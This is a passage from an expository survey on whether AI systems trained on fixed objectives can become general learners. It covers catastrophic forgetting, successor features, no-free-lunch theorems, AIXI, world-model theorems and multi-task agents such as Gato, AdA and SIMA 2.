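A large network has room for two skills but still tends to lose the first when it is trained on the second. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes this forgetting as quick and drastic, and contrasts it with the human brain, which learns one thing after another naturally. The network forgets because different tasks use the same weights. Training on the second task moves each weight in whatever direction improves the second score, and the objective includes no penalty for damage to the first. According to *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*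 (2026), the damage increases with the number of tasks, especially if they are very different. The paper also attributes forgetting to changes in the final layer. When an image classifier learns new categories, for example, the boundaries between its old categories shift towards the new ones.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, even if it forgets nothing, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) looked for it in language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per language, then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured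 how quickly its errors fell, and threw the copy away.

Learning the other languages at first helped most of the models with Vietnamese, and it helped the larger ones more. Eventually every model became slower to learn it. The smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The decline began after roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

language blocks, where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

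That last figure extrapolates the formula well beyond the models tested, and the effect was small enough that differences between the languages sometimes hid it. But the three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the effect did not depend on abrupt switches between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not identify the cause. In one model, over 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but another model kept getting worse without any further rise in inactive units.

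Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks these problems can be solved. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported its launch in July. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method named continual backpropagation.

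Ordinary training gives a network's units random weights only at the start. Continual backpropagation also occasionally gives new random weights to units that contribute little. Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton and colleagues developed the method, reports that as many as 90% of a network's units can go dead over long training, and that networks using the method kept learning much longer, sometimes seemingly without limit. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an undated set of slides by Sutton, Dohare and colleagues, had already argued that better algorithms for continual learning "are not hard to find".

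This is good evidence that loss of plasticity is treatable, but it doesn't establish the claim about forgetting. Resetting idle units gives the network spare capacity for new learning, but training can still change the active units that an old skill depends on.

*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) gives more direct evidence about forgetting. Its method builds on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so gradually erases what the network has learned. The method learns a separate rate of decay for each weight. It was tested on the last layer of a small network trained to imitate 20 outputs of another network. Six outputs never changed, seven changed every 7,500 steps, and seven changed every 500. The method learned to erase quickly where the targets changed often and slowly where they were stable, and it improved accuracy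 on all three groups. Its overall error was about half that of a standard training method.

In a second test, a network read handwritten characters while the researchers reshuffled the labels every 2,500 images. It averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best earlier method, but using a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the last layer did almost as well, at 80%. The old labels never came back, so this test measured quick relearning and not memory. Only the six stable outputs in the imitation test required the network to retain what it had learned while other things changed.

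According to *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of a 2025 talk, Sutton plans to use a related method in Oak, which would learn a separate step size for each weight. The step size controls how fast new information changes the weight. Ramesh and colleagues tested Sutton's early version of this method on a simple problem in which the correct weights kept changing. It reduced the average error from 3.63 to 1.49, and adding adaptive decay reduced it to 1.25.

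A network might also forget less if it could tell which task it was doing. Some networks can pick up a task from recent input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that this ability can reduce forgetting. If the network can infer the current task from its input, training can direct its changes to the weights that matter for that task.

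### Storing what will happen apart from what it is worth

Even if the corridor agent could keep both skills without forgetting, it would still have to learn each one from its own reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes a different approach that keeps the reward separate from what the agent stores. The agent stores what it expects to happen, and calculates the value of those outcomes only when it knows the reward.

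They describe each move by a list of numbers φ, called features, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ·w. The weights w say how much each feature is worth. For each move, the agent learns the total of the features it can expect if it makes that move and then follows some policy:

ψ = φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ describes the first move, φ₂ the second, and so on. If chance is involved, ψ is the average of this sum. The entries of ψ are the successor features. Since each reward is φ·w, the total discounted reward is ψ·w, so a new reward requires only a new w.

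Two features are enough for the corridor. One equals 1 when the agent enters cell 1, and the other equals 1 when it enters cell 5. The weights are (0, 1) for the original reward and (1, 0) after it moves. From cell 3, the agent's stored policies give these values:

| Policy after the first move | First move | Successor features (cell 1, cell 5) | Value with reward at cell 5 | Value with reward at cell 1 |
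|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Right | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always right | Left | (0, 0.729) | 0.729 | 0 |
| Always left | Left | (0.9, 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always left | Right | (0.729, 0) | 0 | 0.729 |

An agent that has stored both policies values each move by whichever policy gives it the higher value. With the reward at cell 1, moving left is worth 0.9 and moving right is worth 0.729, so the agent goes left on its first attempt. It can also handle rewards that neither policy was meant for. If cell 1 pays 2 and cell 5 pays 1, then in cell 4 moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent goes left even though the trip is longer.

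An agent that has stored only "always right" scores both moves from cell 3 at 0, even though it has the reward's location, because its successor features describe what happens if it goes right after the first move, and none of those futures include cell 1. It chooses correctly only in cell 2, where moving left enters cell 1 immediately. So separating the reward from the rest of what an agent has learned helps only where the agent's behaviour was broad enough for it to learn something useful.

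The theory behind the method has the same limit. Barreto and colleagues prove that choosing the best move across all the stored policies does at least as well as the best of those policies. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It can also beat every stored policy if different policies are best in different states. But for the agent that can only go right, the theorem guarantees only a total of at least 0.

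The agent can also represent a reward only if it is a weighted sum of the agent's features. Here the features are "entered cell 1" and "entered cell 5", so the agent could not represent a reward for stepping on cell 3. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) relaxed this requirement and gave guarantees for rewards that the features cannot express exactly. With deep networks, the method produced good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately.

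### Agents that accept a new reward after training

Newer systems go further and train without any task reward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, called zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent first learns from a record of moves and their results. Later, someone supplies a reward, and the agent has to act well on it with no further training or planning. An agent that can do this for many rewards is called a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) states that the environment has to stay the same, so a new wall across the corridor would not count as a new task of this kind.

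In one common version, training repeatedly draws a random list of weights z, treats φ·z as the reward, and teaches a single network to act well for whichever z it receives. When a real task arrives, someone labels a sample of states with the new reward R, and the program finds the z that makes the average of

(R − φ·z)²

as small as possible. The network then acts on that z. The training objective here is as fixed as AlphaZero's: do well on rewards drawn from this family. The agents nevertheless accept rewards they never trained on, which is evidence that a fixed objective does not by itself tie a skill to one score.

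*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Touati and colleagues with simulated bodies. Their agents reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods that had trained fully on each task. The agents' training data was large and varied because programs designed to explore had collected it.

The approach breaks down with poorer data. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) trained agents to reach goals in a maze, using data sets of different size and variety. As the data became scarcer or less varied, the agents predicted higher values but earned low rewards. The Amidar agents had also overestimated unfamiliar states. Training on many rewards cannot make up for a lack of experience in the relevant part of the maze.

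The method also works on real robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used a single model to control a Unitree G1 humanoid. Without further training, the robot walked, raised its arms, sat or crouched when given simple rewards for body speed, wrist height or pelvis height. The same model could copy dances and recover from a hard shove. But its features describe the body relative to itself, so, as *BeJEPA* (2026) points out, its learned goals leave out where the robot is and which way it faces. They can represent a reward for crouching but not one for standing in a particular corner. BeJEPA's own model, which learns about position, did better than a version of BFM-Zero retrained with position as an input.

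Turning a reward into a task vector z introduces errors of its own. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the usual fit minimises the error over all sampled states, which does not guarantee the best policy. A fit that is good on average can be poor in the states the agent will visit.

All of this assumes that someone can label states with the reward beforehand. If the reward is a user's approval, the agent may have to discover what earns it by trial and error. Bagot and colleagues let the agent choose a new z at every step, favouring those it expects to earn a high reward or lead to states it is still uncertain about. They demonstrated this only on a 9-by-9 grid. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, tested a similar method on established benchmarks and found that agents could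 identify and pursue an unknown reward within a few attempts. In the corridor, an agent that has stored both policies would need at most two attempts, because it could walk to one end and, if it found nothing there, walk to the other.

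## Does mathematics rule out a general learner?

Better programs might avoid the failures of the particular programs described so far. But the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s, seem to leave no room for improvement. They imply that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. People often cite them as a reason why every problem needs its own specialised learner.

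### Four possible worlds

Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and each has a hidden label, 0 or 1. That makes four possible worlds. A learner sees the label of A and has to guess the label of B. Leaving aside coin tosses, it can follow only four rules:

| Label of A | Label of B | Guess the same as A | Guess the opposite of A | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
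| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right in two of the four worlds. Seeing that A is 0 eliminates the bottom two, but B differs between the remaining two, so any guess about B is right in only one of them.

More data doesn't help a learner predict the labels of unseen inputs. With n inputs and k possible labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit after the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, and each label for an unseen input is correct in an equal share of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. Most people would guess that input 0 has label 0. But about 288 quintillion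 functions fit the three observations, and as many of them give input 0 the label 9 as give it the label 0.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search, where an algorithm looks for the best value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. They assumed a finite number of points and possible values, and counted only checks of new points. Under these assumptions, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all functions. For example, an algorithm that moves toward lower values is as good at finding a maximum as one that moves toward higher values. An algorithm that beats random search on one class of problems must therefore do worse than random search, on average, on the rest.

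Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when a learner uses earlier problems to predict what the next one will be like, and they illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one of the functions from the 19-label example, and survives a day only if it gives the right label for that day's input. After three days, every survivor is right about three inputs. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through day four. Selection can only strengthen a bias that was present at the start.

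### Which worlds count

The proofs depend on counting all possible worlds equally, and in nearly all of those worlds the labels are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. But no more than one in 500,000 strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and of most of the data tables they tried, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

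A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems, and neural networks seem to favour them even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, such as records of airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small vision networks on the images. Vision networks are built to exploit relations between neighbouring pixels. These images had no meaningful ones, yet the networks predicted the labels of new rows well. Language models showed a similar bias. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained versions of its predecessor, with random weights, tended to produce simple sequences.

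An expert also doesn't have to pick the right method for each problem by hand. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best, there is over a 99% chance that the winner's measured accuracy is within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. This guarantee holds only if later examples come from the same source as the test examples, and in the altered versions of Freeway and Amidar they did not.

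Goldblum and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the theorems should play no part in deciding what assumptions to build into a learner. Wolpert and Macready had already accepted that real problems are not a uniform sample, but pointed out that structure helps only if the algorithm reflects it. Averaged over all possible kinds of structure, every algorithm again performs equally well. The case for general learners therefore rests on the experiments, which suggest that the structure networks favour is common in real data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) draws a more modest lesson from the theorems, which is that for some kinds of structure a larger model is not enough, and the architecture, representation or training data has to supply what is missing. If so, specialised models would keep an advantage on some tasks, but general models would still be possible.

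Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They suggest measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, and prove that a rival can then predict better than their ideal method only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the answers.

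The theorems don't explain the failures in the earlier experiments either. KataGo lost to ring attacks in a game with simple rules, and it could learn to handle the original attack once rings appeared in its training. The theorems apply to every learner, including people, and not only to systems trained on a fixed objective, so if they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would rule it out in humans too.

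### A general agent with a fixed objective

In fact, one of the best-known mathematical definitions of intelligence describes an agent whose objective is fixed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

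Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only kept a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations would score higher, because many environments have some regularity it could use. The measure is based on results across environments, whereas Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns.

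Legg and Hutter considered how such an agent should learn what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language already. They chose a reward signal instead, and write that "in a sense its goal is fixed" because the agent always tries to maximise reward. But the environment determines what earns reward, which might be winning a game or solving a puzzle. The same fixed objective can therefore cover any task that a reward can express, though whether a single number can express every goal is a separate question.

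The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the five-cell corridor, with the game restarting each time it ends, its hypotheses would include a reward at cell 5 and a reward at cell 1. If it goes to cell 5 and gets nothing, the first hypothesis loses its weight and going left becomes more attractive. It needs no retraining, because learning about its environment is part of how it maximises reward.

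Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of arbitrary data. Even with that information, weighing every possible future would take far too much computation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. One way is to store AIXI's choices for a large number of early steps in a table, since later rewards count for very little. But filling in the table requires knowing what AIXI would choose. Legg and Veness faced a similar difficulty in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) when they tried to turn the measure into a practical test.

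Leike and Hutter's main result is more damaging. It concerns the programming language (formally, the reference machine) that defines which environments are simple. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI.

The corridor shows why. Suppose that always going right earns 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and going left would earn 0.8. Suppose also that AIXI's language has a very short program for a world where a single step to the left ends all reward forever, so that AIXI initially gives that world a probability of 10/11. AIXI's expected reward from going left is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so it goes right and collects 0.2. As long as AIXI goes right, that world makes the same predictions as the rest of its beliefs, so nothing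 AIXI experiences counts against that world, and it never finds the better reward.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and can construct one for any computable policy that keeps earning some reward. An AIXI built with one language can therefore score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Requiring the language to translate easily into a standard one only moves the problem to the choice of standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects any appeal to simplicity in defining intelligence.

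A predictor learns the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Extra exploration therefore helps an agent, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. However, this agent has to try actions even when it expects them to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI is thus a good counterexample to the idea that a fixed objective logically excludes generality, but it is little help in designing a real agent.

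### What a general agent has to know

A more recent result concerns agents that people could build. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. "World model" here means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, though researchers also use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators.

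The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching cell 2 and then cell 4, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can watch its choices can then estimate the probability P of any outcome of any move, with an error of at most

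√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.06 for 101 steps and 0.019 for 1,001 steps.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. If the corridor floor is slippery, a step right from cell 3 might succeed 80% of the time and otherwise leave the agent where it is. The agent is given a choice of two goals for its next 100 attempts at that step, either to succeed at most k times or to succeed more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent goes for more than 60 if k is 60, and for at most 95 if k is 95. It switches when k is around 80, so its choices reveal the probability even if no part of its network stores the number explicitly. As Richens and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

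They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent trained on one goal may not need such a model. In the slippery corridor, "always go right" is the best policy whether a step succeeds 80% of the time or 30%, so the success rate cannot be inferred from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove a related result: an agent that optimises only the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal even if the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Training on one goal can therefore leave out knowledge that other goals require, as the work on MuZero had suggested.

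The range of goals matters here, and it can be wide even if the objective is fixed. It need not be enormous, because the proof uses only n carefully chosen goals for each probability. However, all of these goals belong to the same environment. Going from Go to chess changes the environment, and Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge, particularly about cause and effect.

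Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. In this version, an agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the true state, not what the agent sees. The proof also lets the agent wander at random with no time limit, so Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if speed mattered.

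### How much generality is left

Even a broadly capable agent will have weak spots. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that are less than optimal and always choose the same action for a given state and goal. For any failure rate short of total failure, there is some sufficiently long goal on which such an agent will exceed it. Small shortfalls can add up. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one step has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing 500 such steps in a row. The result means that "general" cannot mean equally reliable at everything, but it is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, who limit the length of the goals. Lu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's knowledge of the particular steps a task depends on, such as logging in to a website, and they prove that good performance on suitable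 test goals guarantees an accurate model of those steps.

Richens and colleagues also see a practical limit. An agent can be reliable over long and varied goals only if it can learn an accurate model of its environment, and much of the real world is too complex, changeable or poorly recorded for an agent to learn such a model entirely in advance. They expect that agents will have to keep learning while they act, and that the world will limit how fast they can learn.

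The theorems therefore rule out a learner that succeeds in every conceivable world, and an agent that handles long, varied goals without knowing its environment. They still allow a general learner for a world with regularities like ours, even one with a fixed objective. Experiments are needed to show whether training on many tasks produces the necessary knowledge, and how much variety that takes.

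## What changes when one system is trained on many tasks?

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early test of whether a single network could learn many tasks at once (*IMPALA*, 2018). They trained one network on 30 tasks in a 3D world and another on 57 Atari games. Each network used one set of weights for all its tasks and was not told which task it was facing. For comparison, they also trained "experts", networks of the same kind that each practised a single task.

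Training one network on all the 3D tasks helped a little. It averaged 46.5% of human performance, compared with 44.5% for the experts, which were each trained on a single task. When the researchers also adjusted the shared network's settings during training, it reached 49.4% and beat the experts on tasks involving language and laser tag, among others. On Atari, the shared network did much worse than the experts, averaging 177% of the human score compared with their 958%, although both were trained on each game for 200 million frames. The 3D tasks all take place in the same kind of world, while Atari games look and work very differently from one another. Neither experiment tested the shared network on a task it had not been trained on.

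Four years later, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, taught one network 41 Atari games without letting it play any of them during training. It learned from recordings of DQN agents, which ranged from their first attempts to expert play. Its training objective was to predict the next item in each recording, including the player's actions and the total reward still to come. When the network played, it first predicted the total reward still to come, with the odds shifted towards high totals, and then predicted what a player on course for that total would do. It averaged 126% of the human score, though networks trained on a single game did better.

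Lee and colleagues kept five games out of training, then fine-tuned the network on a million recorded steps from each. It learned these games better than a standard method trained only on those steps. The study left open whether the network could play a new game with no further training.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) extended the same approach well beyond Atari. It describes Gato, a network of 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 control tasks as well as on text and captioned images. Gato could play games, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored at least half as well as a specialist. But it reached the human average in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the human average in 44.

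Gato's broad training helped it learn a new robot task. Its stacking data only showed red blocks being placed on blue ones. Reed and colleagues then trained it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained only on the demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

### Agents that adapt without retraining

In 2021, DeepMind built XLand, a 3D world that can generate a huge number of tasks. Each task combines a game, a landscape and, in some cases, other players (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team later added rules that the player may have to discover (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might vanish and a purple cube might appear in their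 place. The expanded world allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

The team's agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task. Its memory carries over between trials, but its weights stay the same. It earns reward only while the goal is met, so it has to use early trials to find out which objects combine and later trials to act on what it found. AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 new tasks that the team designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players.

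AdA failed at one of these tasks because it required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happened in training. Agents trained on a larger, more varied pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million. Variety alone was not enough, because agents with a simple kind of memory failed to adapt, and agents that practised randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those that focused on tasks at the edge of their ability.

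Like AlphaZero, AdA was trained on one fixed objective, maximising reward, but across a very broad range of tasks. The early argument about fixed objectives had not been tested against such a system. AdA's success shows that a fixed objective does not by itself prevent transfer, at least between tasks in the same kind of world.

*SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from a small version of Gemini, Google's language and vision model, which already had broad knowledge. The team trained the model further on recordings of people playing 3D games, then by reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team tested it on Minecraft and on ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was in its game training. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while its predecessor, which lacked a large language model, completed only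 two.

The Minecraft result is partly due to the large amount of online material about Minecraft in Gemini's training data. ASKA came out only in 2024, so it is a cleaner test, and SIMA 2 completed more than the most basic tasks there too. Human beginners also find these games hard. On their first attempts, they completed roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its game training was in English, so a skill learned from text carried over to moving around in a game.

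Training on games weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. It scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The drop in science is substantial, although the SIMA Team calls the overall regression minor. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still featured SIMA 2 as its agent for virtual worlds.

Another recent system, *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), was trained on far more games, using 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 of them. The researchers chose videos that show the player's controller on screen so that a program could read off the button presses. They kept one game out of training, then fine-tuned the network on it. The earlier training helped but did not replace practice at the new game. The fine-tuned network completed 10% more tasks on average than a network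 trained from scratch on the same data, and up to 52% more on some kinds of task when data was scarce.

### Predicting text is a fixed objective too

A language model reads text as a series of tokens. For a text with tokens s₁ to s_L, training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, based on all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Gato's training used the same formula but counted only text and actions toward the loss, since Gato did not have to predict what it would see next.

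This objective is as fixed as winning at chess, and it is the same for a poem as for a tax form. It resembles the term −π·log p in AlphaZero's objective, which also penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the right answer, in that case the moves the search preferred. But AlphaZero's network predicts only moves in a single game, while a language model predicts almost anything people write.

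### Why learning to predict text transfers

Text contains many tasks that nobody set up deliberately. A bilingual website contains translations, a forum contains questions followed by answers, and a textbook contains exercises with solutions. When a question comes just before its answer, predicting the next tokens means answering the question. Learning one task can also help a model with another. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that models can use text in widely used languages to get better at translating languages with little text.

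Predicting text well also requires some grasp of what the text is about. For example, a passage might read, "Ann puts her keys in the drawer and goes out. Ben moves them to the shelf. Ann comes back and looks for them in the…" A model that only registers which words have appeared might give "drawer" and "shelf" a probability of 0.5 each, which adds 0.69 to the loss if the next word is "drawer". A model that keeps track of what Ann has seen could give "drawer" 0.95 and add only 0.05. This reduction is small, but such reductions add up over the enormous amount of text used in training.

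In the five-cell corridor, training favoured only what affected the agent's one reward. A language model's training also favours only what improves its score, but almost any fact about the world can change the probability of some word in some text. The pressure that keeps a game-playing network narrow therefore makes a language model broad. The model may still not understand everything it reads, because it can lower its loss by memorising common phrases, and training does little to correct errors about facts that few texts depend on.

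Finally, a language model receives its task as part of its input, called the prompt. It can summarise an article and then, if asked, argue against it without retraining, whereas the DQN trained on Frostbite could not switch to playing for the lowest score. The prompt does much the same job as the list of weights z that specifies which reward a behavioural foundation model pursues, except that anyone can write a prompt.

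### A task learned from the prompt

A prompt can also specify a task through examples alone. Suppose the training texts contain many lists of number pairs. In half of them the second number is double the first, and in the other half it is the first number plus 7. None of the lists states its rule. The model now has to predict what follows "5 →" in a list that uses doubling:

| List so far | Rules that fit | Best prediction | Average loss |
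|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → | Both | 10 or 12, 50% each | 0.69 |
| 7 → 14, 5 → | Both | 10 or 12, 50% each | 0.69 |
| 7 → 14, 3 → 6, 5 → | Doubling | 10, near 100% | Near 0 |

The first pair fits both rules, because 14 is both twice 7 and 7 plus 7. The second pair rules out adding 7, which would turn 3 into 10. A model that ignored the earlier pairs would still have an average loss of 0.69 on the last line, so training pushes the weights towards using those pairs to work out the rule. After training, the model can do this with a list it has never seen, without changing its weights.

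This is in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, which could pick up many language tasks from a few examples in a prompt. AdA does something similar, using its earlier trials at a task as the examples. In both cases, slow training changes the weights and produces a network that can learn some new things quickly without changing them further. The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA's training as teaching its memory a learning procedure of its own.

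In-context learning works only for tasks the network can recognise or put together from what it learned in training, and only if the examples fit in its input. Reed and colleagues hoped to teach Gato new tasks by putting demonstrations in its prompt. But Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to show enough of a new task, so they fine-tuned it instead.

### Breadth of data or form of objective?

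Language models differ from AlphaZero both in the breadth of their training and in the form of their objective, since they predict text instead of maximising reward. Comparing only these two systems can't show which difference matters more. Two other kinds of system help, one trained broadly on reward and one trained narrowly on prediction:

| | Trained to maximise reward | Trained to predict the next token |
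|---|---|---|
| One game | AlphaZero's chess network plays only chess | A network trained on Othello games predicts only Othello moves |
| Many tasks | AdA adapts to new tasks in XLand | Language models take on many kinds of task from a prompt |

The Othello network comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues. Othello is a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The researchers trained a small network of the same type as GPT-3 on millions of games written as lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers could also work out which discs were on which squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the new board.

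Next-token prediction therefore taught the network only about what its data depended on, which in this case was an Othello board. Like AlphaZero, it could not hold a conversation. In the table, both systems trained on one game are narrow, while both trained on many tasks can adapt to new ones. This suggests that breadth of training matters more for transfer than the form of the objective, but the evidence is weak because the four systems also differ in size, design and amount of training. Experiments that change one thing at a time are stronger evidence.

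In the CoinRun experiment and in AdA's larger task pool, the reward stayed the same and only the variety of training changed. Reed and colleagues did the equivalent for next-token prediction by training smaller versions of Gato with the same loss on different data, then fine-tuning each on four tasks that none had seen. The table compares these versions with a network that had no earlier training.

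| New task | Trained on all data | Trained only on similar tasks | Trained only on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Close second | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

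Training with the same objective helped, did nothing or did harm, depending on the data and the new task. Training on text and images helped in the 3D world, perhaps because its scenery looks fairly natural, but not in the two tasks that gave the network numbers instead of pictures. No earlier training helped with Boxing, and Reed and colleagues suspect this is because its screen looked so unlike the rest of the data. To help with a new task, broad training data therefore has to include something relevant to it.

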